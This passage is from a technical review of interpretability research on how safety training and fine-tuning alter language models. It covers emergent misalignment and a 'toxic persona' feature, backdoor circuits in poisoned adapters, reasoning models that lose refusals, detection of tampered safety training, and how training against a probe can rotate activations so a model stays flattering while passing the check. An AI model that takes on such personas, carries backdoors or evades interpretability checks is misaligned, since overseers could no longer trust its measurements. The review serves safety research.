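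The researchers tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original type of crosscoder marked 3,176 features as new, and most of them failed the check. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which drops the penalty and instead keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts. Using two features where one would do takes up an extra place, so training favours a single shared feature. Most features this crosscoder marked as new passed the check.

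Some of these features have clear effects on the chat model. To measure the effects, the researchers added groups of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Over the first few words of an answer, adding the half of the candidate features with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ closed 50% of the gap in predictions, and adding the other half closed 6%. The new features included one for false statements by the user and several for different reasons to refuse. About 40% of the new features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

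However, the crosscoder missed a lot. All its features together closed 78% of the gap at the start of an answer but only 59% over whole answers, where the part of the activations it failed to rebuild was at least as informative as the features. The test was also limited to one middle layer of a small model.

Small changes are harder still to find, because features that both models share account for most of the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations from the non-shared features alone. The researchers tested it on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each trained to have one narrow quirk, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. They knew what they were looking for in every case. The method found features that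 could increase or reduce the quirks, and did about as well as a simpler method that inspects the activation differences directly.

Crosscoders are also limited in showing whether training weakened a circuit. Both models share a single activation $f_j$ for each feature, so Minder and colleagues can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that is now active on different prompts. Kassem and colleagues get some evidence on this by adding the feature's direction to the original model. If the quirk appears, the original model already had the means to produce it. But steering can activate a dormant path, so the experiment wouldn't show that the original model ever used that direction without steering.

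## What safety training has been found to change

Amodei guessed that fine-tuning hides a model's abilities without destroying them. Five months later, researchers found something close to this in a small model they had trained to produce less toxic text. Researchers who later studied larger models found support for part of this account and disputed the rest.

### Toxic neurons that training left in place

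Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. Every neuron has two sets of weights. Its key vector $k_i$ determines which activations switch it on, and its value vector $v_i$ is what it then adds to the residual stream:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot x)\,v_i$$

Here $g$ is the layer's nonlinear function. The researchers trained a probe that told toxic comments from ordinary ones with 94% accuracy, then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed the same way as the probe. Many of these neurons made insults and swear words more likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting one of these value vectors from the last layer's activations cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

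They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

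where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those under the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets the strength. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. After about 6,000 pairs, the toxicity score was down to 0.208.

The toxic neurons' weights had hardly changed. The cosine between the old and new weights was above 0.99 throughout the model. But the residual stream that reached these neurons had shifted, so $k_i \cdot x$ was lower and they activated less. This can happen without any weight changing much. For example, if $k_i \cdot x$ used to be 2 and a thousand earlier neurons now each lower it by 0.0025, it falls to −0.5 and the toxic neuron is nearly off.

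Much of the shift came from earlier neurons that were inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron usually has a small negative activation rather than zero, so changing its value vector still moves the residual stream slightly, in the direction opposite to the change.

Training seems to have left the circuit intact but idle. Lee and colleagues made a small edit to the trained model that brought the toxicity score back to 0.458 without making the text less fluent, which confirmed that the neurons still worked. They conclude that DPO bypasses the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it.

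### How much the toxic neurons explain

If DPO works by reducing the activations of toxic neurons, then reducing them in the *original* model should have much the same effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in four models. They picked the 256 neurons in each model that pointed most strongly in the toxic direction, set their activations to the average values they had after DPO, and changed nothing else.

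| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Toxic neurons quieted | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

(The GPT-2 scores differ from the earlier study's partly because the two groups used different toxicity detectors.) The quiet neurons account for at most a quarter of the improvement, and for very little of it in two of the three larger models.

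The rest was spread over the MLP neurons of the whole model. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of them pushed the residual stream less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more. The two effects mostly cancelled, leaving a modest net reduction. Yang and colleagues also set the neurons in the first group to their post-DPO activations in each original model. Toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and 85% and 94% as far in Llama and Gemma.

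That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose these neurons, 239,460 of them in Llama, because they had become less toxic. The classification also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers split it into three directions in GPT-2, many neurons were toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

Both studies find that DPO barely changes the weights and leaves the toxic neurons in place, but they differ on whether DPO works by silencing those neurons. The edit that brought toxicity back doesn't settle this, because turning up neurons that promote insults would probably make almost any model more toxic, however it had been trained.

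In larger models, it is hard to attribute the effect of safety training to the weakening of a particular circuit. Activity in the 256 toxic neurons in Llama-3.1-8B did fall, but this accounted for only about 3% of the reduction in the model's toxicity. Yang and colleagues add that changes spread so thinly may be easy to disturb, which would help explain why safety training is often fragile.

### The toxic persona

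The best-documented case of a single feature changing along with a model's behaviour comes from training that made the behaviour worse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code itself can't have been the cause.

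At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what had changed inside the model. (This is a different Wang from the one who traced GPT-2's name circuit.) They trained one sparse autoencoder on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning. For each feature $j$, they measured the average change over 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers:

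$$\Delta_j = \bar f_j^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_j^{\,\text{before}}$$

Using a single autoencoder avoids the problem of random seeds, though it could miss a feature that fine-tuning created. The researchers ranked 2.1 million features by their average $\Delta_j$ over nine misaligned models. They then steered GPT-4o with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The most effective one was tenth in the ranking. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it is active on prompts that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were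 incoherent, so the effects are unlikely to have come only from damage to the model.

The increase in the feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. It was a more sensitive measure than the models' answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code, but the feature was already noticeably more active at 5%.

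The researchers' explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from its pre-training text, including nasty ones. Training on bad advice strengthens an existing character that is likely to give such advice, and the model takes on the rest of that character's behaviour too. The researchers saw the same generalisation in OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, when they used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers. A "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some of the resulting models.

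The toxic persona is only part of the mechanism, however. Steering with it increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors. Steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Different training sets activated different mixtures of the ten features, and no single feature reproduced the full behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

Corrective training worked quickly. The researchers took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it for another 35 steps of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The lower scores alone don't show that the persona feature had weakened.

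The model corrected with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code, which is one sign that the two kinds of corrective data did different things. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour, while training on the original subject comes closer to undoing what the model learned.

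### One direction shared by several models

Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that misaligned models trained on different data have similar internal representations of misalignment, and that a direction taken from one can suppress misaligned behaviour in others. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, examined three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that Turner's group had published. One was trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on encouragement to take up extreme sports. Training had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. The shifts had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of the same size.

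Nadaf also looked for this structure in the original model by running it on the same answers after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflects how the instruction described the speaker. Subspaces found this way for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, overlapped by 51%, while random subspaces would overlap by less than 0.1%.

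Adding the subspace to the original model's activations caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. When Nadaf blocked the subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to none, though the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Blocking it after fine-tuning removed only 36% of the misalignment.

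These results support the idea that narrow training uses an existing persona. Given the 36% figure, either the trained model has other ways to produce the behaviour or the block didn't work fully, and both possibilities need checking afterwards. The evidence comes from one researcher and one original model. Developers had already trained that model to follow instructions, so the results don't show that the persona comes from pre-training.

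### Replications and failures in 2026

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies OpenAI's method to open-weight models and adds a check that cancels out features that change only because of the training data's subject. It also found features that can make a model misaligned or realign it. But the final features were selected by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mentioned things like jailbreaks, harmful content or mockery, so it's not surprising that they look like nasty characters.

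Nadaf, however, couldn't reproduce the contrast that originally defined the phenomenon. The models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and slightly more often, 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, after training on the same code presented as teaching material.

Rates this low may not mean much, because fine-tuning on harmless preferences can produce similar ones. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes misalignment in human terms, reports that fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences led to 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.9%), and fine-tuning on a taste for toilet humour led to 4.5%. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on deliberately flawed code. The rates of 28% and 45% in Nadaf's main experiments are much harder to dismiss, even allowing for differences in the questions and the judge.

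The training method matters as well. Researchers often fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The rank is the number of independent directions in which $BA$ can change the layer's output. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes using ranks from 1 to 64 to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write insecure code. Broad misalignment was highest at rank 1 and fell almost to zero as the rank increased. Activity along the persona direction also fell. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, misalignment never rose much above 2%.

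One interpretation is that a low-rank change is too small to build a separate circuit for insecure code, so training strengthens the existing persona, which also writes insecure code. With the same data, a larger change can build the separate circuit and leave the persona unchanged. If so, results from low-rank fine-tuning may be weak evidence about ordinary post-training, which usually changes all the weights.

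*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports the same rapid recovery from misalignment at first, but traces most of it to the length of the answers in the corrective data. After making the lengths comparable, the researchers could repeatedly switch models between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They also found no internal signal that reliably predicted misalignment. The models' representations kept drifting back and forth during training, whether their behaviour was improving or getting worse.

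This means that a feature's rise in one training run is weak evidence of what will happen with another model, dataset or training method. It doesn't show that OpenAI's persona feature is an illusion, since OpenAI's researchers tested the feature causally in a much larger model.

### Reasoning training and hidden refusals

Training a model for something useful can also make it less safe as a side effect. Models trained to reason at length before answering often comply with harmful requests that ordinary chat models refuse. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue that these models still have the mechanism for refusing, but that reasoning masks it.

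The researchers worked mainly with small Llama and Qwen models trained on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The version with 8 billion parameters, R1-8B, gave harmful answers to 33% of the requests in a standard test called JailbreakBench, and R1-7B did so for 45%. Adding safety reminders or examples to the prompt lowered these rates to as low as 17% and 23%, but also reduced accuracy on school maths problems by up to 13 percentage points. This apparent trade-off between safety and reasoning led the researchers to their hypothesis.

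To test it, they removed the parts of the model that mattered most for reasoning. They scored each weight by its size times the strength of its typical input:

$$S = |W| \cdot \lVert X \rVert_2$$

The researchers took the top 40% for reasoning problems, excluded anything also in the top 30% for a set of safety examples, and set what remained of that 40% to zero. Both models became clearly safer. Removing a random 20% had little effect, so damage alone doesn't explain why the models refused more.

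The experiment is suggestive, but three details weaken it. The researchers reported the improvement on two tests. They had already used one of them, JailbreakBench, to choose the percentages, and the other to build the safety examples. A model that has lost much of its ability to reason may also score better because its answers are too poor to be harmful. Finally, the researchers say that the R1 models were not built from models with safety training, so it's unclear what original mechanism the reasoning could be masking, although the models may have picked up some tendency to refuse from other text.

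To make the repair, Li and colleagues trained a small adapter for 300 steps. The adapter made the full model's activations on harmful requests resemble those of the cut-down model, while keeping its activations on reasoning problems the same.

| Model | Harmful answers before | After repair | Maths accuracy before | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 33% | 0% | 88% | 87% |
| R1-7B | 45% | 1% | 92% | 91% |
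| OpenThinker-7B | 43% | 0% | 93% | 91% |
| R1-14B | 23% | 0% | 94% | 94% |

Models trained with a rival method on over 50,000 examples of safe reasoning still gave harmful answers 7 to 27% of the time, and their maths accuracy fell by 13 to 25 points. Moving a model towards a state it could already reach was evidently easier than teaching it new answers, which fits the masking account.

This doesn't prove the account, because the cut-down model also had a reminder in its input not to produce harmful content when it generated the target activations. The adapter may simply have taught the full model to behave as if the reminder were always there. OpenThinker-7B is the most plausible case of masking, since its developers started from a version of Qwen that already had safety training, but the neuron-removal experiment covered only the two R1 models.

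### Four patterns in the activations

Many people publish altered versions of open models that refuse less. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, asked whether one can recognise these alterations without testing the model's answers. For each of three safety concepts, Messenger wrote 16 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The direction between the two group averages gives each prompt a score, and the separation between the groups is

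$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^+ - \mu^-}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average scores of the harmful and harmless prompts and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is their typical spread. Messenger compared 14 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and distinguished four patterns. The cosine in the table compares the direction in the altered model with that in the original.

| What happened to safety training | Separation | Cosine with original direction |
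|---|---|---|
| Absent, or replaced by training without refusals | 0.5 to 1.4 | – |
| Weight edit that shrank the separation and turned the direction | 3.33 | 0.30 |
| Weight edit that mainly turned the direction | 4.54 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning that changed behaviour only | 5.45 | Preserved |

The model in the bottom row distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones as sharply as a safe model does, but it complied with 97% of the harmful ones. The alteration had changed only how the model responded after it recognised harm. Someone checking the safety training by measuring this internal separation would have concluded that the training was intact.

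The taxonomy is useful as a list of possibilities, but its measurements are uncertain. Each of the lower three rows is based on one model. The 95% confidence intervals for the separations had a median width of 3.4, so a separation measured at 3.33 could easily belong on either side of Messenger's cutoff of 3.5. The direction in the third row has a cosine of 0.84 with the original, above the 0.8 that the detector requires, so that model would pass if similarity were the only test.

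Cutoffs set on 13 of the 14 models correctly classified the one left out in 10 of 14 cases. Models with greater separation tended to give fewer harmful answers (correlation −0.55), but the rank correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, labelled as an ordinary chat model with no sign of tampering, had a separation of only 1.39 and complied with 95% of harmful requests.

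### Telling removal from suppression

Suppose two models have stopped flattering their users. Training has removed the mechanism that produced the flattery in one and suppressed it in the other. Their answers are identical, so researchers need another way to tell them apart.

One way is to see how quickly each model relearns the behaviour. If $n_{\text{trained}}$ is the number of examples it takes to bring flattery back to a chosen level, and $n_{\text{control}}$ is the number that a comparable model needs if it has never learned to flatter, the saving is

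$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{trained}}}{n_{\text{control}}}$$

Needing 40 examples instead of 2,000 is a saving of 98%, so most of the mechanism must have survived. A saving near zero would suggest that the mechanism had been removed.

Getting a control model is the difficult part. Pre-training text is full of flattery, so someone would have to train a comparable model without it, at great expense. Without a control, fast relearning is ambiguous, because a model that can write a warm birthday message might pick up flattery from 40 examples even if training had destroyed the original circuit.

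In 2024, Deeb and Roger found a way around this for factual knowledge. They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the others. The models couldn't infer the second group from the first because the facts were independent. Most of the lost accuracy still came back, which means the information had remained in the weights. Behaviours are harder to test this way, because one example of flattery teaches a model something about the next.

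The rapid recovery from emergent misalignment is also an example of relearning, in this case of good behaviour. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes pairing each of 12 kinds of harmful training with each of 12 kinds of corrective training in three open models. Most of the corrective data reduced misalignment to a low level, whatever had caused it. If the models were learning good behaviour from scratch, the match between the harmful and corrective data would probably matter more. This suggests that the harmful training had suppressed the models' earlier behaviour rather than erased it, although answer length could account for some of the speed of recovery.

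Researchers can also probe the trained model for leftover information. Messenger did this in effect, by finding the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in a model that complied with 97% of the harmful ones. As usual with probes, a negative result doesn't prove that the information was removed.

One can also measure how strongly a mechanism must be activated to bring the behaviour back. Nadaf edited a model's weights to stop them from writing along the persona subspace, then added the subspace directly to the activations at increasing strength. The behaviour returned at the same strength as in the unedited model, whereas it should have needed a higher strength if the edit had removed the disposition.

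This evidence is weaker than it seems because the push bypasses the edited weights and tests only whether later layers still respond. But when Nadaf remeasured the persona subspace in the edited model, about 97% of it lay within the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared. The model was still producing the same activations there, so the edit had failed.

Finally, researchers can test the model on inputs unlike those used in training. This needs no control because the weights stay fixed, so any flattery that appears must come from something the model already had. The inputs shouldn't ask for the behaviour, since a model that flatters when told to is only following instructions. In Nadaf's edited model, one type of prompt raised the preference for misaligned answers above the level that counted as a return of the behaviour. Such a return is good evidence of suppression, but a model that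 passes every test may still have the mechanism, because the tests may not have included an input that activates it.

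## Training guided by the circuit, and its effect on later checks

When a behaviour depends on small changes to hundreds of thousands of neurons, as toxicity seems to in Llama-3.1-8B, researchers have little hope of following one circuit from before training to after it. Some researchers instead change the training so that circuits become small enough to check thoroughly. Others influence what a model learns during training by using a direction they have already found.

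### Condensing a circuit

Circuit Condensation, the method that Senthil Kumar proposed, starts with a model that already performs some behaviour, a set of prompt pairs, and the graph of gated edges that researchers use to search it. All the learning happens in a low-rank adapter, and the model's own weights stay fixed. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the open edges by their estimated effect, using a version of EAP-IG.
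2. Close the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. With those edges closed, train the adapter to bring the model's next-token probabilities back towards the original model's.
4. Test the result on new prompts. Keep the cut if the model passes, and otherwise restore the previous state and try a cut half the size.

The loop approximates the solution to this problem:

$$\min_{z,\,\theta}\ \lVert z \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{acc}(z,\theta) \geq \text{acc}_{\text{full}} - 0.05, \qquad \rho(\theta) \leq 1.05$$

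Here $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of open gates, $\theta$ is the adapter's weights, and $\text{acc}_{\text{full}}$ is the accuracy with every gate open. The last condition uses $\rho$, the adapted model's perplexity divided by the original's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a cut that damages the model in general fails this condition.

The third step uses the original model's probabilities as its target. If Senthil Kumar had trained the adapter on the right answers instead, it could have learned the task afresh through the remaining edges, and the small circuit would have been unrelated to the original one.

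Senthil Kumar tried four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The condensed circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the original models in 30 of the 32 combinations, and 8.1 times smaller on average. The same loop without the adapter produced circuits 7.4 times larger, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights. Circuits shrank about 18-fold for choosing a name and for continuing a repeated sequence, but only 2.7-fold for completing the documentation of a Python function. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, the condensed circuit was larger than the one found in the original model, with 453 edges against 240.

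If a circuit is small, a computer can test every subset of its edges. A circuit with 13 edges has only 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar tested 19 circuits this way and found that 11 were minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of their edges was accurate enough. Seven of the other eight had one to three unnecessary edges. The smallest ordinary circuit of comparable accuracy had 68 edges and therefore about $3 \times 10^{20}$ subsets, too many to test. A minimal circuit may not be the only one that can do the task.

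### Whether the small circuit describes the original model

The name task in GPT-2 gives the best comparison, because researchers had already traced its circuit by hand and assigned roles to 26 heads. An ordinary search found 25 of them and 36 others with no known role. Condensation left 24 heads, of which 17 were in the published circuit. It kept all three main name movers and dropped three of the eight backups. Senthil Kumar therefore calls the result a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a full reconstruction.

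Some evidence suggests that condensation keeps routes the original model was already using. The edges it kept typically all ranked in the top 13% of edges in the original model. The condensed circuits also chose the same answer as the original models on about 96.5% of test prompts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because step 3 trains the adapter to match the original's outputs, and two models can give the same outputs for different reasons.

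Senthil Kumar also tested the mechanism directly. In the published account, the S-inhibition heads carry information about the repeated name to the end of the sentence, so swapping that information between two prompts should flip the answer. It did so in 93% of pairs in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in an ordinary circuit of matching accuracy, and 64.5% in the unmodified model. The account therefore fits the condensed circuit much better than the full model, probably in part because backup heads and other routes remain active in the full model. The condensed circuit simplifies what GPT-2 does, and someone who studied only that circuit would overestimate how often the swap works in the full model.

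Condensation also raised perplexity by a median of 9% on text that wasn't used in the procedure. The edge count doesn't include computation inside each head, MLP and adapter, so a graph with three edges may still contain complicated computation.

To check whether safety training weakened a circuit, it would be safer to condense the original model once, then measure the resulting edges in the uncondensed models from before and after safety training. Condensing both models would add two more training runs to the comparison, and each run might select different edges.

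### Models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models from scratch on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has few input and output connections, which makes training less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

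Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, uses nine connections, so a diagram can include every part. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron as its key to find the opening mark, and the second as its value to determine which mark to copy.

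A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is some evidence that the ordinary models use a similar circuit, although they could make the same mistake without it.

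*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the surviving weights one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

Weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the most capable systems. They also struggled to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. The circuits they interpreted by hand came from three tasks chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

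One proposal for explaining an existing model is to train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at every layer. Training encourages the two models to work even when some layers come from one and some from the other. The results are preliminary. The sparse model would be a substitute for the original, as a transcoder is for an MLP, so researchers would still have to check that both compute the answer in the same way.

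### Making only the change sparse

The sparse adapters that Masiak and colleagues used for their backdoor experiments are a compromise. They leave the original weights $W$ alone and make only the addition sparse:

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(Ax)\big)$$

An ordinary adapter uses $BAx$. Here ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, TopK keeps only the $k$ largest of the $r$ numbers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Each unit has a row of $A$, which determines when it switches on, and a column of $B$, which it adds to the layer's output. Training builds the new behaviour directly into these units, so a researcher looking for what fine-tuning added can search only these units.

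Masiak and colleagues trained matching pairs of sparse and ordinary adapters on the same poisoned data. The sparse one had the smaller backdoor circuit in all 30 pairs. These are the median results for Gemma 2 2B, where "skill kept" is the share of the adapter's improvement in following instructions that survived when they removed the backdoor circuit:

| Layers with adapters | Circuit size, ordinary | Circuit size, sparse | Skill kept, ordinary | Skill kept, sparse |
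|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 12% |
| Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 28% | 98% |
| All 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% | 102% | 103% |

The sizes are shares of the adapter. In the nine-layer case, removing as many random units as the circuit contained left the backdoor working in the sparse adapter but destroyed it in the ordinary one, whose "circuit" was most of the adapter. With only one layer, removing even the sparse circuit usually meant losing most of the useful training.

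They also tested the search on circuits in known locations. During training, they let the backdoor examples update only certain units, such as 8 of the 64 in each adapter. The search returned circuits with a median of 98% of their units inside the chosen set, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. When they confined the backdoor to two units per adapter, the median fell to 39%, far above the 3.1% expected by chance.

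This approach avoids the question of whether findings about an altered model apply to the original, but a backdoor learned through a sparse adapter may still work differently from one learned through ordinary fine-tuning. Developers also have to use the sparse adapter from the beginning, so the approach doesn't help someone who downloads a model that is already poisoned. Masiak and colleagues didn't try to interpret the individual units, so they can remove the circuit but can't describe it.

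### Adding an unwanted direction during training

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions that correspond to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from a written description of the trait. As with the refusal directions, they take the difference between average activations, at the layer where steering has the strongest effect. They can use the vector to watch for the trait or to suppress it in a finished model. More surprisingly, adding the vector while fine-tuning on data that would teach the trait makes the model learn less of it.

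Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in the same year, removes chosen directions during training instead. For a unit vector $\hat v$, the two interventions are roughly

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta \hat v \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \leftarrow h - (\hat v^\top h)\,\hat v$$

It seems odd that adding a direction and removing it could both stop a model from learning a trait. A simple example shows how. Suppose that the weights contribute an amount $w$ of flattery and the researcher adds $\beta$. The training answers call for a total of 5, so the loss and its slope are

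$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w + \beta - 5)^2, \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dw} = w + \beta - 5$$

The model starts with $w = 1$. In ordinary training, $\beta$ is 0 and $w$ rises to 5. If the researcher adds 3 throughout training, $w$ only has to rise to 2, and it stays at 2 when the researcher stops adding 3. If the researcher subtracts 2 instead, $w$ has to rise to 7, and the model ends up more flattering than ordinary training would have made it.

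Under ablation, $w$ has no effect on the output, so training leaves it at 1. But the answers are still less flattering than the data, so training will increase flattery by any other available route. Adding the direction instead leaves less pressure to increase flattery, because the model already fits the data. In practice, another route may not appear, as when Nadaf's block on the persona subspace also kept the model from learning the bad advice.

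### Less sycophancy, but not always more refusal

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested the method on three Qwen3.5 base models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. They collected a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,400 queries, and selected the sparse autoencoder feature whose average activity differed most between the two kinds of answer. Steering confirmed that this feature affected behaviour. In the smallest model, adding its direction turned 87.7% of independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 57.4% of sycophantic answers independent.

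They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones, adding the direction wherever the model was predicting part of an answer. Afterwards they stopped adding it and tested each model on 400 new prompts. In the largest model, the rate of sycophantic answers was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a relative reduction of 62%. Those two figures imply rates of about 86% after ordinary fine-tuning and 33% after training with the direction added. Subtracting a modest amount of the direction during training left the models more sycophantic, as expected from the simple example.

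The reduction in sycophancy was only partly specific to the chosen feature. At high strengths, adding random autoencoder directions to the largest model reduced sycophancy at least as much as adding the chosen one. At low strengths, though, reversing the chosen feature's sign changed sycophancy more than reversing the sign of any of the three random directions, in all three models. Very strong additions also made the text repetitive, which can lower the sycophancy score without improving the model.

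The experiment also limited how much sycophancy the models picked up from bad data. It didn't reliably reduce sycophancy below its starting level, so it doesn't show training weakening an existing circuit. Wang and colleagues caution that their explanation is a prediction that the experiments support, and that the weights may not have learned the exact opposite of the added vector.

Wang and colleagues hoped that a less sycophantic model would also refuse more harmful requests. On 296 such requests, refusals rose by only 1.7 points in the largest model and fell by 7.1 points in the smallest. The results were better when each request ended with a line of emotional pressure, such as an appeal to trust. Ordinary sycophantic training had cut refusals under pressure by 27.7 points in the largest model, and training with the added direction recovered 26.4 of those points. The medium-sized model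 recovered more than half of its loss. But these figures come from selected versions of the models, and Wang and colleagues describe some of the training recipes as exploratory.

Africa and Holmes had tried a similar idea with a made-up word in place of a direction, and it didn't work for sycophancy. A direction may supply the trait more reliably than a word, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

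### Interpretability as a test set

Machine learning researchers normally keep some data out of training and use it as a test set. A good score is informative because the model wasn't trained to achieve it. Amodei told Patel that he saw alignment methods as an extended training set and interpretability as an extended test set, "more like an assessment than an intervention". If developers train a model to do well on the assessment, a good result is no longer very informative. He added that checking interpretability results too many times could cause the same problem, though in a milder form because people would be adjusting the model by hand rather than with an automatic optimiser.

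The danger is clearest when developers put a measurement into the loss. Suppose they measure flattery by the projection $\phi^\top h$ and train on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\phi^\top h$$

Training can halve the projection onto $\phi$ by halving the flattery. It can also rotate the activation away from $\phi$, as in the earlier 60-degree example, and adjust later layers so that the answers stay as flattering as before. If raters like flattery, the second solution scores better because it lowers the projection and keeps their approval.

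Wang and colleagues didn't penalise a measurement in this way, but adding a direction can still make that direction unreliable as a later check. In the simple example above, the added 3 keeps $w$ at 2 instead of 5. If the model also learned some flattery in another way, a researcher who looked only at $w$ would miss it. After such training, researchers would do better to look for the behaviour's direction again from scratch, or to use a measure that wasn't part of the training.

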